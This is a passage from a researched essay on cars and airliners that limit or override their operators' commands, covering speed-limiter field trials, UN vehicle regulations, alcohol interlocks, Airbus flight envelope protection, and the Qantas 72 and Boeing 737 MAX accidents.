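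Drivers would be much more likely to notice a false intervention. The driver turns the wheel, the car keeps going the other way, and she could reasonably conclude that the steering has broken. Dixon and colleagues also found that people disliked blocked input more than losing control to the car, which suggests that decoupling could be unpopular, though their scenarios were different.

Since drivers can't correct a false intervention in time, Hesse and colleagues argue that the system would have to be extremely reliable. They also raise the legal questions of whether a car may disconnect its driver and who is at fault if it then crashes.

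### Sharing the wheel

The main alternative is haptic shared control, in which the driver and the computer both act on the same steering wheel and the driver can feel the computer's force. Wang, Na and colleagues (2020), in *Decision-Making in Driver-Automation Shared Control*, distinguish this from systems that mix the two inputs electronically, for instance through steer-by-wire. A simple formula for mixing is

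$$u_s = \lambda u_h + (1-\lambda)u_c$$

where $u_h$ is the driver's input, $u_c$ is the computer's, and $u_s$ is what the car does. The weight $\lambda$ runs from 0, where the computer has full control, to 1, where the driver does. Decoupling sets $\lambda$ to 0 for a moment. A compromise can be worse than either extreme. If $\lambda$ is 0.5, the driver steers ten degrees right around an obstacle and the computer steers ten degrees left around it, the car goes straight into it.

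With haptic shared control, the steering wheel still shows where the road wheels are pointing. A driver who feels the wheel push back can give way or push harder, and if she pushes harder, the computer can detect her resistance. Wang and colleagues cite experiments in which continuous feedback through the wheel worked better than switching between manual and automatic control, and others in which it reduced drivers' workload.

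Haptic shared control doesn't solve the problem with emergency steering, because DLR's first experiment already used a forceful version of it. Drivers felt the torque and resisted it before they could work out what it meant. Haptic shared control makes more sense when a driver starts to change lanes beside a motorcycle, because she has time to look again if the wheel stiffens as she begins to turn it.

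Drivers also seem to use the wheel instinctively when they disagree with a car. In *Take the Wheel* (2016), Mok, Johns and colleagues had a simulated self-driving car weave within its lane. One group could correct the car by grabbing the wheel without switching off the automation, and nine of its drivers intervened. The other group was told only about an off button. Only five of its drivers intervened, and four of them tried the wheel first. The drivers in this study were overruling the car, so it doesn't show how people react when a car overrules them. It does suggest that if a car ignores the steering wheel, the first thing many people would try won't work.

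### What lane-keeping systems lead drivers to believe

Emergency steering is so rare that most drivers would have little chance to learn from it. Lane-keeping systems steer much more often and may affect what people think the car can do. For *Understanding Lane-Keeping Assist*, Sullivan and Flannagan recruited 32 drivers for five weekly trips of about an hour and a half each. Half drove a car that continuously steered towards the middle of the lane, and the other half drove one that intervened only when it neared the edge.

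After each trip, the drivers rated on a five-point scale how suitable the systems were for various conditions. Those with the lane-centring car rated its steering assistance 1.2 points higher for curvy roads. They also rated it higher for roads with potholes or objects in the way, although neither system responded to these. They even rated the car's adaptive cruise control about 0.8 points higher for dealing with stopped vehicles, though the two cars had similar cruise control.

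Sullivan and Flannagan suggest that frequent, noticeable steering made drivers more confident in the car as a whole. But the two groups drove different models, so something else about the cars could have caused the difference. Price is an unlikely explanation, since the lane-centring car cost about $9,000 less.

Experience corrected some of these beliefs. Over the five trips, drivers overall became less likely to think that lane keeping was suitable for construction zones or roads with objects, potholes, pedestrians or cyclists. They didn't become more realistic about cruise control, and still strongly agreed that it detected vehicles of every size, despite the warning in the manual. If the same happens with overrides, a driver whose car correctly keeps her away from a motorcycle could believe that it would also detect a ladder on the road. This is a guess, because most lane-keeping corrections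 don't contradict a deliberate command.

### What the UN rules allow

UN Regulation No. 157 partly settles whether a car may ignore its driver. It covers automated lane keeping systems, which do all the driving on roads that have a barrier between the two directions of traffic and no pedestrians or cyclists. In the version with Amendment 4, UNECE, the UN's economic commission for Europe, generally lets the driver overrule the car by steering with more than a certain force for a certain time, or by braking harder than the car does. The steering threshold must depend on whether the driver is attentive, which the car can judge from where she is looking.

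As an exception, if the car detects an imminent collision risk caused by the driver's input, the effect of that input on any control "may be reduced or suppressed". Manufacturers may build such a system but don't have to. Another clause lets the automated system delay switching off during an emergency manoeuvre until the risk of collision has passed.

If the woman on the motorway indicated, the car would normally issue a takeover request, as the regulation requires. If she then turned the wheel towards the motorcycle, the car could weaken or ignore her steering, but it would have to record that it had done so. The regulation's list of things the car must show the driver includes emergency manoeuvres but not suppressed input. A manufacturer could therefore satisfy that list with a car that blocks her steering without telling her why.

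Newer rules will cover automated driving more broadly. In June 2026, a UN vehicle standards forum adopted the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). They consist of a UN Regulation and a parallel Global Technical Regulation (GlobalAutoRegs, *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)*, 2026). The UN Regulation, provisionally No. 185, was not yet in force in early December 2026. It takes effect after six months unless more than a fifth of the participating countries object, according to the United Nations (2026) notice of 30 July.

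The drafters considered whether these cars should be able to suppress a person's input. In June 2025, a year before the vote, China proposed a change to the draft's "provision on suppression of controls", according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2025). That doesn't establish whether the adopted text keeps the provision or gives cars the same freedom as No. 157.

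## Cars that refuse to speed up or to start

A speed limiter can override a driver's press on the accelerator many times a week. Most drivers will never experience an emergency swerve, and those who do will have about a second to react. Researchers have had people drive with speed limiters for months, longer than any laboratory study of overrides could last.

The technology is called intelligent speed assistance, or intelligent speed adaptation in older studies. The car finds the speed limit from a digital map and its satellite position, from a camera that reads road signs, or from both. What it does with the limit depends on the design:

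- A warning system displays the limit and flashes, beeps or vibrates if the driver exceeds it.
- A resisting pedal pushes back at the limit, but the driver can press through it.
- A limiter that the driver can overrule ignores the accelerator above the limit until she presses a button or pushes the pedal hard.
- A limiter that the driver can't overrule ignores the accelerator above the limit whatever she does.

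The last kind is rare outside simulators. *Would those who need ISA use it* notes that even systems called mandatory usually let the driver opt out in an emergency. All four have an advantage over most overrides in the driving studies so far because the driver can usually see the reason on a road sign.

### Six weeks with a limiter in Tilburg

The strictest long trial ran in the Dutch city of Tilburg from October 1999 to October 2000. It used 20 cars and a bus on roads with limits of 30, 50 and 80 km/h, according to Rijkswaterstaat's *Intelligent Speed Adaptation*. The organisers lent the cars to 120 people from randomly selected households in one district, for six weeks each. If a car exceeded the limit, the system restricted its fuel supply, but drivers could overrule it with an emergency button. *Driver acceptance of mandatory intelligent speed adaptation* (Katteler, 2005) covers the car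 drivers' opinions.

During the trial, 65% of drivers favoured the limiter and 10–15% opposed it. Two months after giving the car back, 68% favoured it. Before the trial, nine of 17 stakeholders had predicted that at most 35% of drivers would accept it.

Support had fallen from 84% at the start, but Katteler argues that the limiter didn't put people off. Support was already down to 73% before the drivers got their cars. Among people outside the district, who had little or no contact with the trial, it started at about 54% and fell to between 41% and 45%. He thinks that publicity in the district had inflated the first answers, and that 54% is a more realistic starting point for the test drivers too, which would mean that their acceptance rose.

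This correction is plausible, but its baseline comes from other people. Residents of the same district who didn't get a car are a better comparison, because the researchers assigned households to the two groups at random. These neighbours heard about the limiter and shared the roads with the limited cars, and their support ended up at about the same level as the drivers'. Driving a speed-limited car for six weeks therefore seems to have made little difference to acceptance.

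Of the drivers who answered, 58% said they had come to appreciate the limiter more, and 15% said less. However, 48% of the neighbours also said they had come to appreciate it more, while measured support was falling in both groups. It would therefore be unwise to rely on what people say about how an override has changed their minds.

Much of the support also came from people who did not see speeding as a real problem. After driving with the limiter, 41% of the test drivers favoured it without seeing such a problem, compared with 22% of people who had no contact with the trial. The share who favoured it and did see a problem was nearly the same in both groups, at 24% and 22%. Katteler calls support without concern about speeding opportunistic and expects it to be less stable.

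The drivers' most serious complaint was that cars without limiters followed them closely, which made them feel hurried when they couldn't speed up. A self-driving car that refuses to speed or to squeeze into a gap could put its passengers in the same position.

### Six months with a limiter in Britain

In the British trials, drivers could overrule the limiter at any time, and the car recorded when they did. *Overall Field Trial Results* (Lai, Chorlton and Carsten, 2007) describes trials with 79 people in Leeds and Leicestershire who each had a car for six months. Some were private motorists, and others were fleet drivers recruited through their employers. The limiter was off for the first month, on for the next four, and off again for the last. The participants drove 352,109 km with the limiter on.

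*Executive Summary of Project Results* (Carsten, Fowkes and colleagues, 2008) describes a speed limiter that stopped the driver from accelerating past the speed limit and could brake gently if the car went too fast downhill. The driver could override it by pressing a red button on the steering wheel or pushing the accelerator to the floor. The limiter came back on when the car dropped below the limit or entered a new speed zone.

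| Speed limit | Distance driven with the limiter overruled | Distance above the limit: month before | With the limiter on | Month after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 mph | 13.3% | 43.2% | 42.4% | 46.8% |
| 30 mph | 8.1% | 39.5% | 35.0% | 39.0% |
| 40 mph | 7.7% | 28.4% | 23.9% | 28.5% |
| 50 mph | 7.0% | 27.8% | 24.1% | 28.7% |
| 60 mph | 1.3% | 6.8% | 5.7% | 7.6% |
| 70 mph | 16.3% | 31.3% | 24.5% | 33.0% |

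The reductions look small partly because the limiter had some tolerance so that cars could still reach the limit uphill, which let them go slightly over it on flat roads. The limiter had more effect on the fastest driving. On 70 mph roads, the speed below which drivers covered 85% of the distance fell from 78 to 74 mph. The figures for 20 mph roads are weak because only about half the drivers drove on them and they made up less than 1% of the distance.

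Drivers overruled the limiter most on 70 mph roads, which were mainly motorways. Men, younger drivers, and people who had said beforehand that they intended to speed overruled it more than other drivers did. Fleet drivers overruled it less than private motorists on 30 mph roads but more on 70 mph roads. Lai and colleagues conclude that the people who most need the limiter tend to use it least.

Drivers also overruled the limiter more often the further they drove, and the researchers found no point at which this levelled off. Yet satisfaction with the limiter generally improved after a dip in the first month. The two trends are compatible, since a limiter is less of a nuisance if you can override it when you are in a hurry. Drivers came to feel significantly more in control of their ability to disengage it, probably because they learned how easy it was. However, satisfaction was highest after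 the researchers had switched the limiter off, and people may judge a restriction less harshly once it has gone.

In the first of the four trials, with 20 private motorists in Leeds, drivers' sense of control over whether they sped generally increased with the limiter. Lai, Chorlton and colleagues had expected it to decrease (*Results of Field Trial 1*, 2005). The most likely explanation is that drivers could overrule the limiter, so the result probably doesn't apply to a car they can't overrule.

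Many drivers who had kept to the limit by watching the speedometer came to rely on the limiter instead, pressing the accelerator and letting the car cap their speed. Speeding returned to about its earlier level in the final month, when the limiter was off. In the Leeds trial, journeys took longer with the limiter and drivers went through more amber lights, which the researchers attributed to drivers trying to make up lost time.

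A related trial with a single truck driver shows why behaviour is a poor guide to acceptance. He drove with a speed limiter for six weeks while delivering parcels in Leicestershire. According to Carsten and colleagues, he disliked it from the start, trusted it less than he had expected to, and trusted it even less after they had removed it. But he overruled it for less than half a percent of the distance he drove, so the driving data alone would suggest that he was satisfied with it.

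### A limiter that works or one that people accept

The British project also used a simulator to test a limiter that drivers couldn't overrule. Twenty-six people drove along a rural road behind slow vehicles and had repeated chances to overtake. When they could overrule the limiter, they overtook about as often as without one, because they disabled it first. When they couldn't overrule it, they attempted to overtake about half as often, and successful overtakes fell by 59%.

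Less overtaking is generally safer, but the overtakes that drivers did attempt with the strict limiter were riskier. Drivers ran further into the hatched area where the extra lane ended, spent about a second longer in it, and showed some signs of cutting in more sharply. This resembles the case of the ladder on the motorway. The limiter applies the speed limit correctly, but once a driver is alongside a truck and running out of road, preventing the car from accelerating could be more dangerous than letting it speed up.

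Even so, a strict limiter should prevent far more crashes overall. Carsten and colleagues used a model to predict that limiters would prevent 10% of fatal accidents between 2010 and 2070 if Britain left them to the market, and 26% if the government required them and eventually stopped drivers from overruling them. Part of this gap arises because more cars would have limiters under the requirement, so it overstates the effect of letting drivers overrule them. TransportXtra reports a more direct comparison from a modelling study for British government advisers, in which a mandatory limiter in every vehicle could prevent up to 29% of injury accidents and a voluntary one 12%.

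Drivers tend to accept systems that inform them more readily than systems that control their speed. In a Finnish trial that Katteler cites, 62% of 24 test drivers said they could accept an informing system in their own car, and 48% said they could accept a compulsory limiter. In a French trial, cars with several kinds of system covered almost 200,000 km. Verkeersspecialist's *Eerste onderzoeksresultaten van Lavia zijn positief* (2007) reports that drivers accepted the informing version best, while a "half-open" version, between informing and full control, reduced speed most. Edinburgh Napier University's *Adoption and application of Intelligent Speed Assistance in UK Vehicles* (2024) also reports that systems which intervene reduce speeding more than advisory ones, but notes the importance of public acceptance and of voluntary systems that drivers can overrule.

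The EU settled this in favour of acceptance. *ISA Interface Study* (Carsten, Ezenwa and colleagues, 2020) quotes the requirements of Regulation 2019/2144. The system must be able to make drivers aware, through the accelerator or some other feedback, that they are exceeding the limit. Drivers must be able to switch it off, and it must come back on each time they start the car. It also "shall not affect the possibility, for the drivers, of exceeding" the speed that the system prompts. A carmaker can therefore fit a limiter only if drivers can exceed the speed it sets. It can also comply by fitting a warning, which doesn't override the driver's commands.

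A Dutch study from 2004, also cited by Katteler, found that political party representatives had reservations about compulsory speed limiters because these restricted drivers' freedom of choice. The EU rule, which has applied to all new cars since July 2024, avoids that objection but still annoys many drivers.

### Beeps, wrong limits and the off switch

Some of the annoyance comes from using a warning instead of a limiter. In the *ISA Interface Study*, 30 people drove with five designs in the Leeds simulator. They rated each design from −50 (very pleasant) to +50 (very annoying), then rated it again as if they had a passenger in the front seat.

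| Design | Driving alone | With a passenger |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated beeps | 15.5 | 24.4 |
| Vibrating pedal | 22.3 | 23.3 |
| Limiter with vibrating pedal | 9.6 | 9.0 |
| Resisting pedal | 3.2 | −1.5 |
| Limiter alone | −3.5 | −13.3 |

The limiter was the only design that people found pleasant on both counts, even though it blocked their command most directly. Drivers could override it by pushing the pedal down quickly. Carsten and colleagues suggest that people liked it better with a passenger because the passenger couldn't tell that it was working, whereas everyone in the car can hear a beep and know that the driver is speeding. Drivers seem to mind being corrected in front of somebody at least as much as losing a few miles per hour. The passenger was imaginary, though, and each drive covered only about 14 km.

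The system also gets the speed limit wrong on real roads, where the British safety organisation Thatcham Research tested three cars. The EU measures accuracy by distance driven, as Awan (2026) explains, so a car scores well if it shows the right limit for most of a long road. Thatcham instead counted how often the car was right when the limit changed. This lowered the worst car's score from 91.3% to 74.3%, according to Auto Express, and the best car's from 98% to 90%, according to Bodyshop Magazine's *Thatcham Research calls for Intelligent Speed Assist rethink*. When measured by distance, even the worst car was just above the EU's required standard.

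The second measure is probably closer to what drivers notice. Drivers don't give a car credit for displaying the correct limit for forty miles, but a beep just after a sign, when they are driving at the legal speed, is a false warning. Euro NCAP's *On-road driving* distinguishes between reading the limit as too high, which can be dangerous, and reading it as too low, which can frustrate drivers. Euro NCAP tested speed assistance on a short route of 100 km until 2025, and made its road tests much more extensive in 2026.

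Thatcham's chief engineer for driver assistance told Auto Express that these errors are why people switch the system off. Surveys support him only in part. In a British survey by the consumer organisation Which?, drivers were most likely to disable speed assistance, and most who did so said they felt they didn't need it. GB News' *Drivers warn of 'terrifying' car features that make steering wheel 'suddenly spin'* reports that nearly half of users switch it off at least sometimes. Lane keeping came second at 42%, and half of those who turned it off found it dangerous, annoying or distracting.

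Individual complaints do mention errors. *‘Dangerous’, ‘annoying’ and ‘absolutely hopeless’* reports that one driver told Which? his Kia's loud warning was particularly annoying when the stored speed limit was out of date. He was happier with a newer Kia, whose warning was much quieter. The carmaker could have fixed either the volume or the errors without fixing the other.

Professional drivers switch systems off too. ETSC's *HGV safety systems frequently deactivated by drivers, according to German survey* (2026) summarises a German survey of more than 500 truck drivers, in which 59% didn't use their assistance systems continuously. They disabled lane keeping most often (56%), followed by speed assistance.

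MdynamiX's *Assessment of Advanced Driver Assistance and Dynamic Control Assistance Systems (ADAS/DCAS)* (2025), the largest recent European survey, with almost 13,500 responses, suggests that drivers don't object to a car controlling their speed as such. Adaptive cruise control brakes and accelerates by itself for long periods, yet only 12.8% of drivers actively switched it off, against 30.7% for lane keeping. They also trusted it more (3.76 against 2.80). This could be because drivers choose when to turn cruise control on and set its speed, while lane keeping intervenes without the driver's request. It could also be because lane keeping is less precise, according to the survey, which can't separate the two explanations.

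### When the car treats a command as a mistake

Pedal-error systems block acceleration because the driver probably wants to stop, unlike speed limiters, which block it even though the driver wants to go faster. People sometimes press the accelerator when they mean to brake, and when the car surges forward they press harder. UN Regulation No. 175 sets requirements for systems that detect this. If a car is standing close to an obstacle and the driver suddenly floors the accelerator, the system suppresses the acceleration. Japan has decided to require such systems in new automatic passenger cars from September 2028.

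Japan's best-known case is a 2019 crash in Tokyo's Ikebukuro district, in which an 87-year-old driver killed a woman and her three-year-old daughter. He insisted that he had braked and that the car was at fault, but the court found that he had pressed the accelerator. A driver who believes he is braking would have no reason to resent a car that overrides his command to accelerate, because he wants it to stop.

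That makes pedal error one of the easiest overrides to justify, as long as the car has detected the situation correctly. But the car has to infer the driver's intention from the movement of a foot. In the Leeds interface study, drivers overruled the limiter by pushing the accelerator down by at least 30% of its travel within a quarter of a second. A pedal-error system would take the same sudden stamp on the pedal as a sign of a mistake. A car with both systems would have to use its surroundings to tell the two apart, and if a driver really did need to pull away fast near an obstacle, pressing harder would make the car less likely to respond.

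This fits what players wanted in the guardian-angel game, where most accepted an override when the driver was tired or distracted, and far fewer did when the driver was acting deliberately. It doesn't show how people react when a pedal-error system intervenes by mistake. A driver prevented from getting out of a truck's way would have a much better reason to be angry than one kept to 30 mph.

### Cars that won't start

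Some cars already have an alcohol interlock, which requires a breath sample before each journey and locks the ignition if the driver's alcohol level is above a threshold. *A Belgian qualitative field trial on alcohol ignition interlocks* explains that the device also requires further samples at random intervals on the road. If the driver fails or refuses one, the device sounds an alarm but doesn't shut off the engine, since it only interferes with the ignition.

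The US Congress went further in the Infrastructure Investment and Jobs Act of 2021. It told the road safety regulator, NHTSA, to require technology in new cars that passively detects an impaired driver and can "prevent or limit" the car's operation. The system might monitor the driver's eyes and steering, or measure alcohol in the air or through the skin, so drivers wouldn't have to blow into anything. NHTSA missed the law's November 2024 deadline for the final rule.

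The law doesn't require cars to have any kind of remote control. Opponents nevertheless call the technology a "kill switch", which wrongly suggests that the police or the government could stop a car from a distance. In November 2023, the House of Representatives voted 229 to 201 against an amendment to block its funding. Even without remote control, a system that automatically determines whether a car's owner is fit to drive is a severe override, and the word "limit" leaves open what the car would do if it detected impairment on a motorway. The interlock's designers avoided that problem by designing it never to stop a moving car.

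False interventions are a stronger objection. Suppose that one trip in 200 begins with a drunk driver, and that a system catches 99% of drunk drivers and wrongly refuses 1% of sober ones. In 10,000 trips, it would correctly refuse about 50 drivers and wrongly refuse about 100, so two in three refusals would be mistakes. For only one refusal in ten to be a mistake, it could wrongly refuse no more than about one sober driver in 1,800. These numbers are illustrative, but the problem arises whenever sober trips greatly outnumber drunk ones.

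A driver whose car wrongly refuses to let her drive would also be worse off than one with a faulty speed limiter. She can't point to a road sign that proves the car wrong, and if she can't overrule the system, she is stuck, perhaps late at night or on the way to a hospital. Letting drivers overrule the system would avoid this, but drunk drivers would then overrule it too.

### Limiters for convicted speeders

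US states have taken a narrower approach to speeding. From July 2026, a law Virginia passed in 2025 lets judges order a limiter for people convicted of driving at more than 100 mph. Washington State passed a law the same year that introduces limiters, starting in 2029, for drivers with serious speeding records. These laws address the problem seen in the British trials, where the people who sped most also overruled the limiter most.

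Limiters for only some drivers are also likely to be more popular than a limiter for everyone. The Leicestershire truck driver thought limiters were justified only for novices, speed offenders and drivers who had recently regained their licence. In a separate test-track trial by Carsten and colleagues, 33 motorcyclists also thought limiters were most justified for novices, the young and offenders. Somewhat similarly, a driver in Cork thought everyone should have a car that takes over, "just not me".

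About half of US drivers overall would accept a car that actively slowed itself down, according to IIHS's *Intelligent Speed Assistance Test and Rating Protocol* (2026). That figure comes from a survey about systems people hadn't experienced. A driver with a court-ordered limiter, however, knows that it is a punishment, or at least an alternative to one, so she may resent the judge more than the car.

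### Resentment or reasonable objection?

If reactance, the urge to restore a lost freedom, explained most of this resistance, drivers should mind more restrictive systems more, but in the interface study they minded the limiter least. Drivers should also find speeding more attractive once a car prevents it. There is some sign of this in the British drivers, who agreed more strongly after four months with the limiter that speeding would make them feel good. But their intention to speed fell, and once the researchers switched the limiter off, the drivers sped about as much as they had before the trial. If this was reactance, it had little effect on their driving.

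Most of the motorcyclists deliberately tried to exceed the limit during their test rides. Carsten and colleagues attributed this to novelty, which seems a better explanation than defiance because the riders were on a closed track and wanted to find out what the device did.

Errors explain some of the resistance better. Drivers can reasonably switch off a warning that is wrong at one speed-limit change in four. But errors don't explain why the British drivers overrode the limiter twice as often on 70 mph roads as on 30 mph roads. The Which? survey suggests that many people switch speed assistance off because they think they are driving safely and don't want help. Many of the motorway drivers presumably knew the limit but disagreed with it and thought 78 mph was fine, so a more accurate car wouldn't change their minds.

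The "kill switch" campaign is the most likely example of reactance, because people were angry about a loss of freedom before anyone had driven a car with the technology. But some of that anger is a sensible response to the risk of being wrongly refused. The speed trials don't show how much anger would remain if the car were always right, because nearly all of their drivers could overrule it. The Tilburg limiter, which had only an emergency button, came closest to a firm refusal, and about two-thirds of its drivers favoured it.

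## Airliners that limit the pilot's commands

Airbus aircraft limit how steeply pilots can bank, climb or dive. Unlike most drivers in the speed-limiter trials, the pilots generally can't override these limits. Airlines have flown with them since the A320 entered service in 1988, so aviation has far more experience with them than the car industry has with anything similar. Airline pilots are also highly trained, so it is harder to attribute their objections to overconfidence.

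### How the computer limits a command

In older airliners, cables and hydraulics carry the pilot's movements to the control surfaces, the movable panels on the wings and tail that steer the aircraft. In a fly-by-wire airliner, the pilot's controls send electrical signals to computers, which calculate how far to move each surface. Engineers can therefore program the computers to keep the aircraft within a safe range of speeds, angles and loads. They call this flight envelope protection. When an Airbus pilot pulls back on the sidestick, a small joystick beside the seat, it works roughly like this:

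1. The computer treats the movement as a request for a certain load factor, which is the lift divided by the aircraft's weight. Level flight is 1 g, and at 2 g people feel twice as heavy as usual.
2. The computer compares the request with the load limit. It also checks the speed, the pitch (how far the nose points up or down) and the angle of attack, which is the angle at which the wing meets the air. If the angle of attack gets too high, the wing stalls and loses lift.
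3. If the request is within all the limits, the computer moves the elevators on the tail to produce it. If it isn't, the computer delivers only as much as the limits allow, however long the pilot holds the stick back.
4. The computer measures how the aircraft responds and adjusts the elevators.

Considering only the load limit, the result is

$$n = \max(-1, \min(n_p, 2.5))$$

where $n_p$ is the load that the pilot's movement would otherwise produce and $n$ is the load the aircraft delivers. A pull that would have produced 3.5 g produces 2.5 g.

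Airbus (2023) says that "normal law", the aircraft's usual mode, includes protections against stalling, excessive speed and extreme pitch. FlyByWire, which documents the A320 for flight simulators, gives figures for load, bank and pitch.

| Quantity | Limit in normal law |
|---|---|
| Load | −1 to +2.5 g, or 0 to +2 g with the flaps out |
| Bank | 67° with the stick held fully to one side, 33° with the stick released |
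| Pitch | 30° nose up, 15° nose down |
| Angle of attack | Just short of a stall |
| Speed | Slightly above the maximum operating speed |

A level turn at a bank angle of $\phi$ requires a load of $1/\cos\phi$, which is about 2.6 g at 67°, so a much steeper level turn would exceed the load limit even if there were no bank limit.

These limits are milder than a car's refusal to change lanes, because a pilot who asks for too much still gets most of it. Pilots can also make use of them. Airbus (2023) advises crews who suddenly need to avoid something to pull the stick fully back "without any limitation" and rely on the stall protection. Many of the British drivers used their speed limiters in a similar way. But Airbus adds that crews must start the stall recovery procedure at once if they get a stall warning, because a fault may have put the aircraft into a mode without the protection. Pilots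 therefore need to know both where the limit is and when it has stopped working.

### Boeing's softer limits

Boeing took a softer approach with its 777, as Rogers (1999) explains in *Pilot Authority and Aircraft Protections*, a paper for the Air Line Pilots Association, a US pilots' union. As the aircraft approaches a limit, the controls get heavier and warnings go off, but a pilot who keeps pulling can stall or overstress the plane. Pilots can also shut off the main flight computers with a guarded overhead switch. Rogers found no similarly easy way to do this in an Airbus.

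The difference may come partly from the controls. Rogers mentions unpublished research suggesting that a gradual increase in force works poorly on a control that moves only a short distance, such as a sidestick, so Airbus may have had no choice. A self-driving car that takes commands by touchscreen or speech would have the same problem. A passenger can't overcome resistance by pressing an icon harder, so the car would need to give them some other way to insist.

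### What pilots think of hard limits

There is little survey evidence on how pilots compare the two designs. Surveys from around the end of the 1990s were mostly about cockpit automation in general, which includes autopilots that carry out the pilots' own instructions. Pilots had become more positive about automation as it proved effective, but they still worried about challenges to their authority. Rogers argues against hard limits in much more detail, but he was writing for a pilots' union, so his paper is weak evidence of what pilots in general think.

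Rogers accepts that protections have tended to reduce accidents, but he wants pilots to have a simple way to overrule them in an emergency. He mainly argues that designers can't predict every situation, so a system that prevents pilot error may introduce design error instead. His best example is an A320 that landed on a wet runway in Warsaw in 1993. The aircraft locked out reverse thrust until sensors detected enough weight on the wheels on both sides, to stop pilots from using it by accident in the air. Because the aircraft was aquaplaning, the sensors didn't detect enough weight, and the crew couldn't slow it down in time. It ran off the end of the runway, and two people died.

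Of the aviation cases here, this is the closest to a self-driving car rejecting a driver's command. The crew gave a clear command, and the aircraft didn't carry it out because its sensors had misread the situation. Airbus changed the system to make a repeat less likely. But according to Rogers, pilots still couldn't override it in 1999, although the accident report had recommended looking into an override for emergencies.

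His argument for letting pilots exceed 2.5 g is less convincing. Aviation Today (1999) quotes Rogers, who flew the A320, as saying that too much load may damage an aircraft but that its structure is "more severely compromised by terrain impact". Pilots who agree with him cite a China Airlines Boeing 747 that dived over the Pacific in 1985. Its crew pulled well over 2.5 g to recover. But the aircraft had rolled over before the dive, and a limit on bank might have prevented it from diving.

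The union also tested an A330 and a 777 in simulated escapes from terrain. It found no distinct advantage in aircraft performance from Boeing's soft limits. The Airbus procedure was easier because the pilot only had to apply full thrust and pull the stick all the way back, while a 777 pilot had to hold the nose at the right angle. Rogers' committee suggested that the 777 should respond to a sharp pull with the most it could deliver within the limits, but let the pilot pull past them if necessary. That seems better than either existing design, at least when the pilot has time for a second pull.

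### Qantas Flight 72

On 7 October 2008, a Qantas A330 was cruising in clear weather at 37,000 feet off Western Australia when it suddenly dived. The dive threw almost everyone not wearing a seat belt against the ceiling and injured at least 119 of the 315 people on board, 12 of them seriously. *In-flight upset* (2011), a report by Australia's transport accident investigators, the ATSB, traces the dive to bad sensor data and a flaw in how the flight computers handled it.

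The A330 has three units that supply the angle of attack, each with its own sensor. The computers normally averaged the first two readings and compared both with the third. If one of the first two jumped away from the others, the computers used the last good value for 1.2 seconds, then accepted the next pair of readings without the usual filtering. On Flight 72, the first unit was producing brief false spikes, and one occurred just as the 1.2 seconds ended. The computers averaged a false reading of 50.6° with a true one of 2.3° and got about 26°. An A330 normally flies at between 1° and 10°, so they moved the elevators to push the nose down and prevent a stall, although the aircraft was not close to stalling.

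The autopilot had disconnected two minutes earlier, so the captain was flying by hand. He pulled back on the sidestick within about a second. According to the ATSB, this had no effect on the aircraft's pitch for about 1.8 seconds, after which the aircraft responded normally. It lost 690 feet before he could start climbing. Less than three minutes after the first dive, it pitched down again, less violently. He pulled back again, and this time the stick had no effect for about 2.8 seconds. The computers then switched to "alternate law", which has no stall protection.

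The crew received many warnings, but none helped. In the two minutes before the first dive there were at least 22 caution chimes, ten stall warnings and seven overspeed warnings, so the aircraft was supposedly flying both too slowly and too fast. No message indicated a problem with the flight controls. Even a spoken reason, like those the drivers at Bosch liked, would not have helped if it was based on the same data, because the captain would have heard that his aircraft was about to stall.

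Afterwards, the captain used as little automation as he could. He flew by hand using the standby instruments, turned off automatic thrust control, and descended cautiously in wide circles in case the aircraft dived again. AIN (2017), an aviation news outlet, describes him as constantly worried about another dive during the approach. The ATSB thinks the stream of messages would also have made the crew less willing to trust the aircraft's systems. The crew distrusted much more than the stall protection, which was sensible because they couldn't tell which systems the fault affected.

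The crew could have prevented the first dive only by switching off part of the faulty unit, and the ATSB didn't think it reasonable to expect this of them. Airbus issued a procedure for the fault eight days after the accident (ATSB, 2011). When the same fault occurred on another Qantas A330 that December, the crew switched off the relevant part after 28 seconds. A crew that met the fault in 2006, before there was a procedure, had taken 30 minutes. This compares only two flights, but the gap is so large that knowing what to do probably explains most of it.

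### The Boeing 737 MAX

The two 737 MAX accidents show that a pilot's formal ability to overrule a system can be of little use. *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* (Creedy, 2019) explains that Boeing added software called MCAS to make the MAX handle like earlier 737s when the nose was too high. MCAS pushes the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, whereas the Airbus limits cap the pilot's command. Pilots adjust the same surface to trim the aircraft, so that it flies steadily without constant pressure on the controls. They could stop MCAS by trimming the nose up with a switch on the control column, but it could start again five seconds after they released the switch.

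On 29 October 2018, Lion Air Flight 610 took off from Jakarta with a faulty angle-of-attack sensor. *Final Report B38M (PK-LQP) en route northeast of Jakarta Indonesia* (2019), by the Indonesian accident investigators KNKT, found that MCAS relied on this sensor alone and that Boeing hadn't disclosed the system. The captain pulled back and trimmed the nose up more than 20 times, and each time MCAS trimmed it down again. His control column shook to warn of a stall, and messages appeared about conflicting speed and altitude readings, but none identified MCAS. He then handed over to the first officer, who didn't trim up enough to cancel MCAS's nose-down trim. The aircraft crashed 13 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board.

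On earlier 737s, pulling back on the column stopped automatic nose-down trim. Boeing disabled this feature for MCAS, which was meant to work while the pilot was pulling back, so the crew's most natural response didn't stop the system. Drivers who instinctively grab the steering wheel would probably make the same mistake.

Two switches between the pilots' seats could have stopped MCAS by cutting power to the trim motor. Another crew had used them the day before, when the same aircraft had the same problem, and had landed safely. A third pilot in their cockpit may have helped. Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise a trim fault and follow the existing checklist, but investigators found that nobody had told the pilots how to respond quickly to this malfunction (Euronews, 2019). The investigators also criticised the airline's maintenance and the crew's actions. *Lion Air Flight 610* (Molloy,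 2019) lists nine contributing factors, so it would be wrong to blame the secrecy alone.

The second accident makes this clearer, because by then Boeing had told airlines about MCAS and reminded pilots of the switches. On 10 March 2019, the same kind of false reading triggered MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 shortly after take-off from Addis Ababa. The crew pulled back and trimmed the nose up, and after MCAS had pushed it down twice, they cut power to the trim motor. They then had to trim with a hand wheel, but the aircraft was flying so fast that the force of the air made the wheel too hard to turn. They apparently restored power to use the electric trim. MCAS pushed the nose down once more, and the aircraft crashed, killing all 157 people on board.

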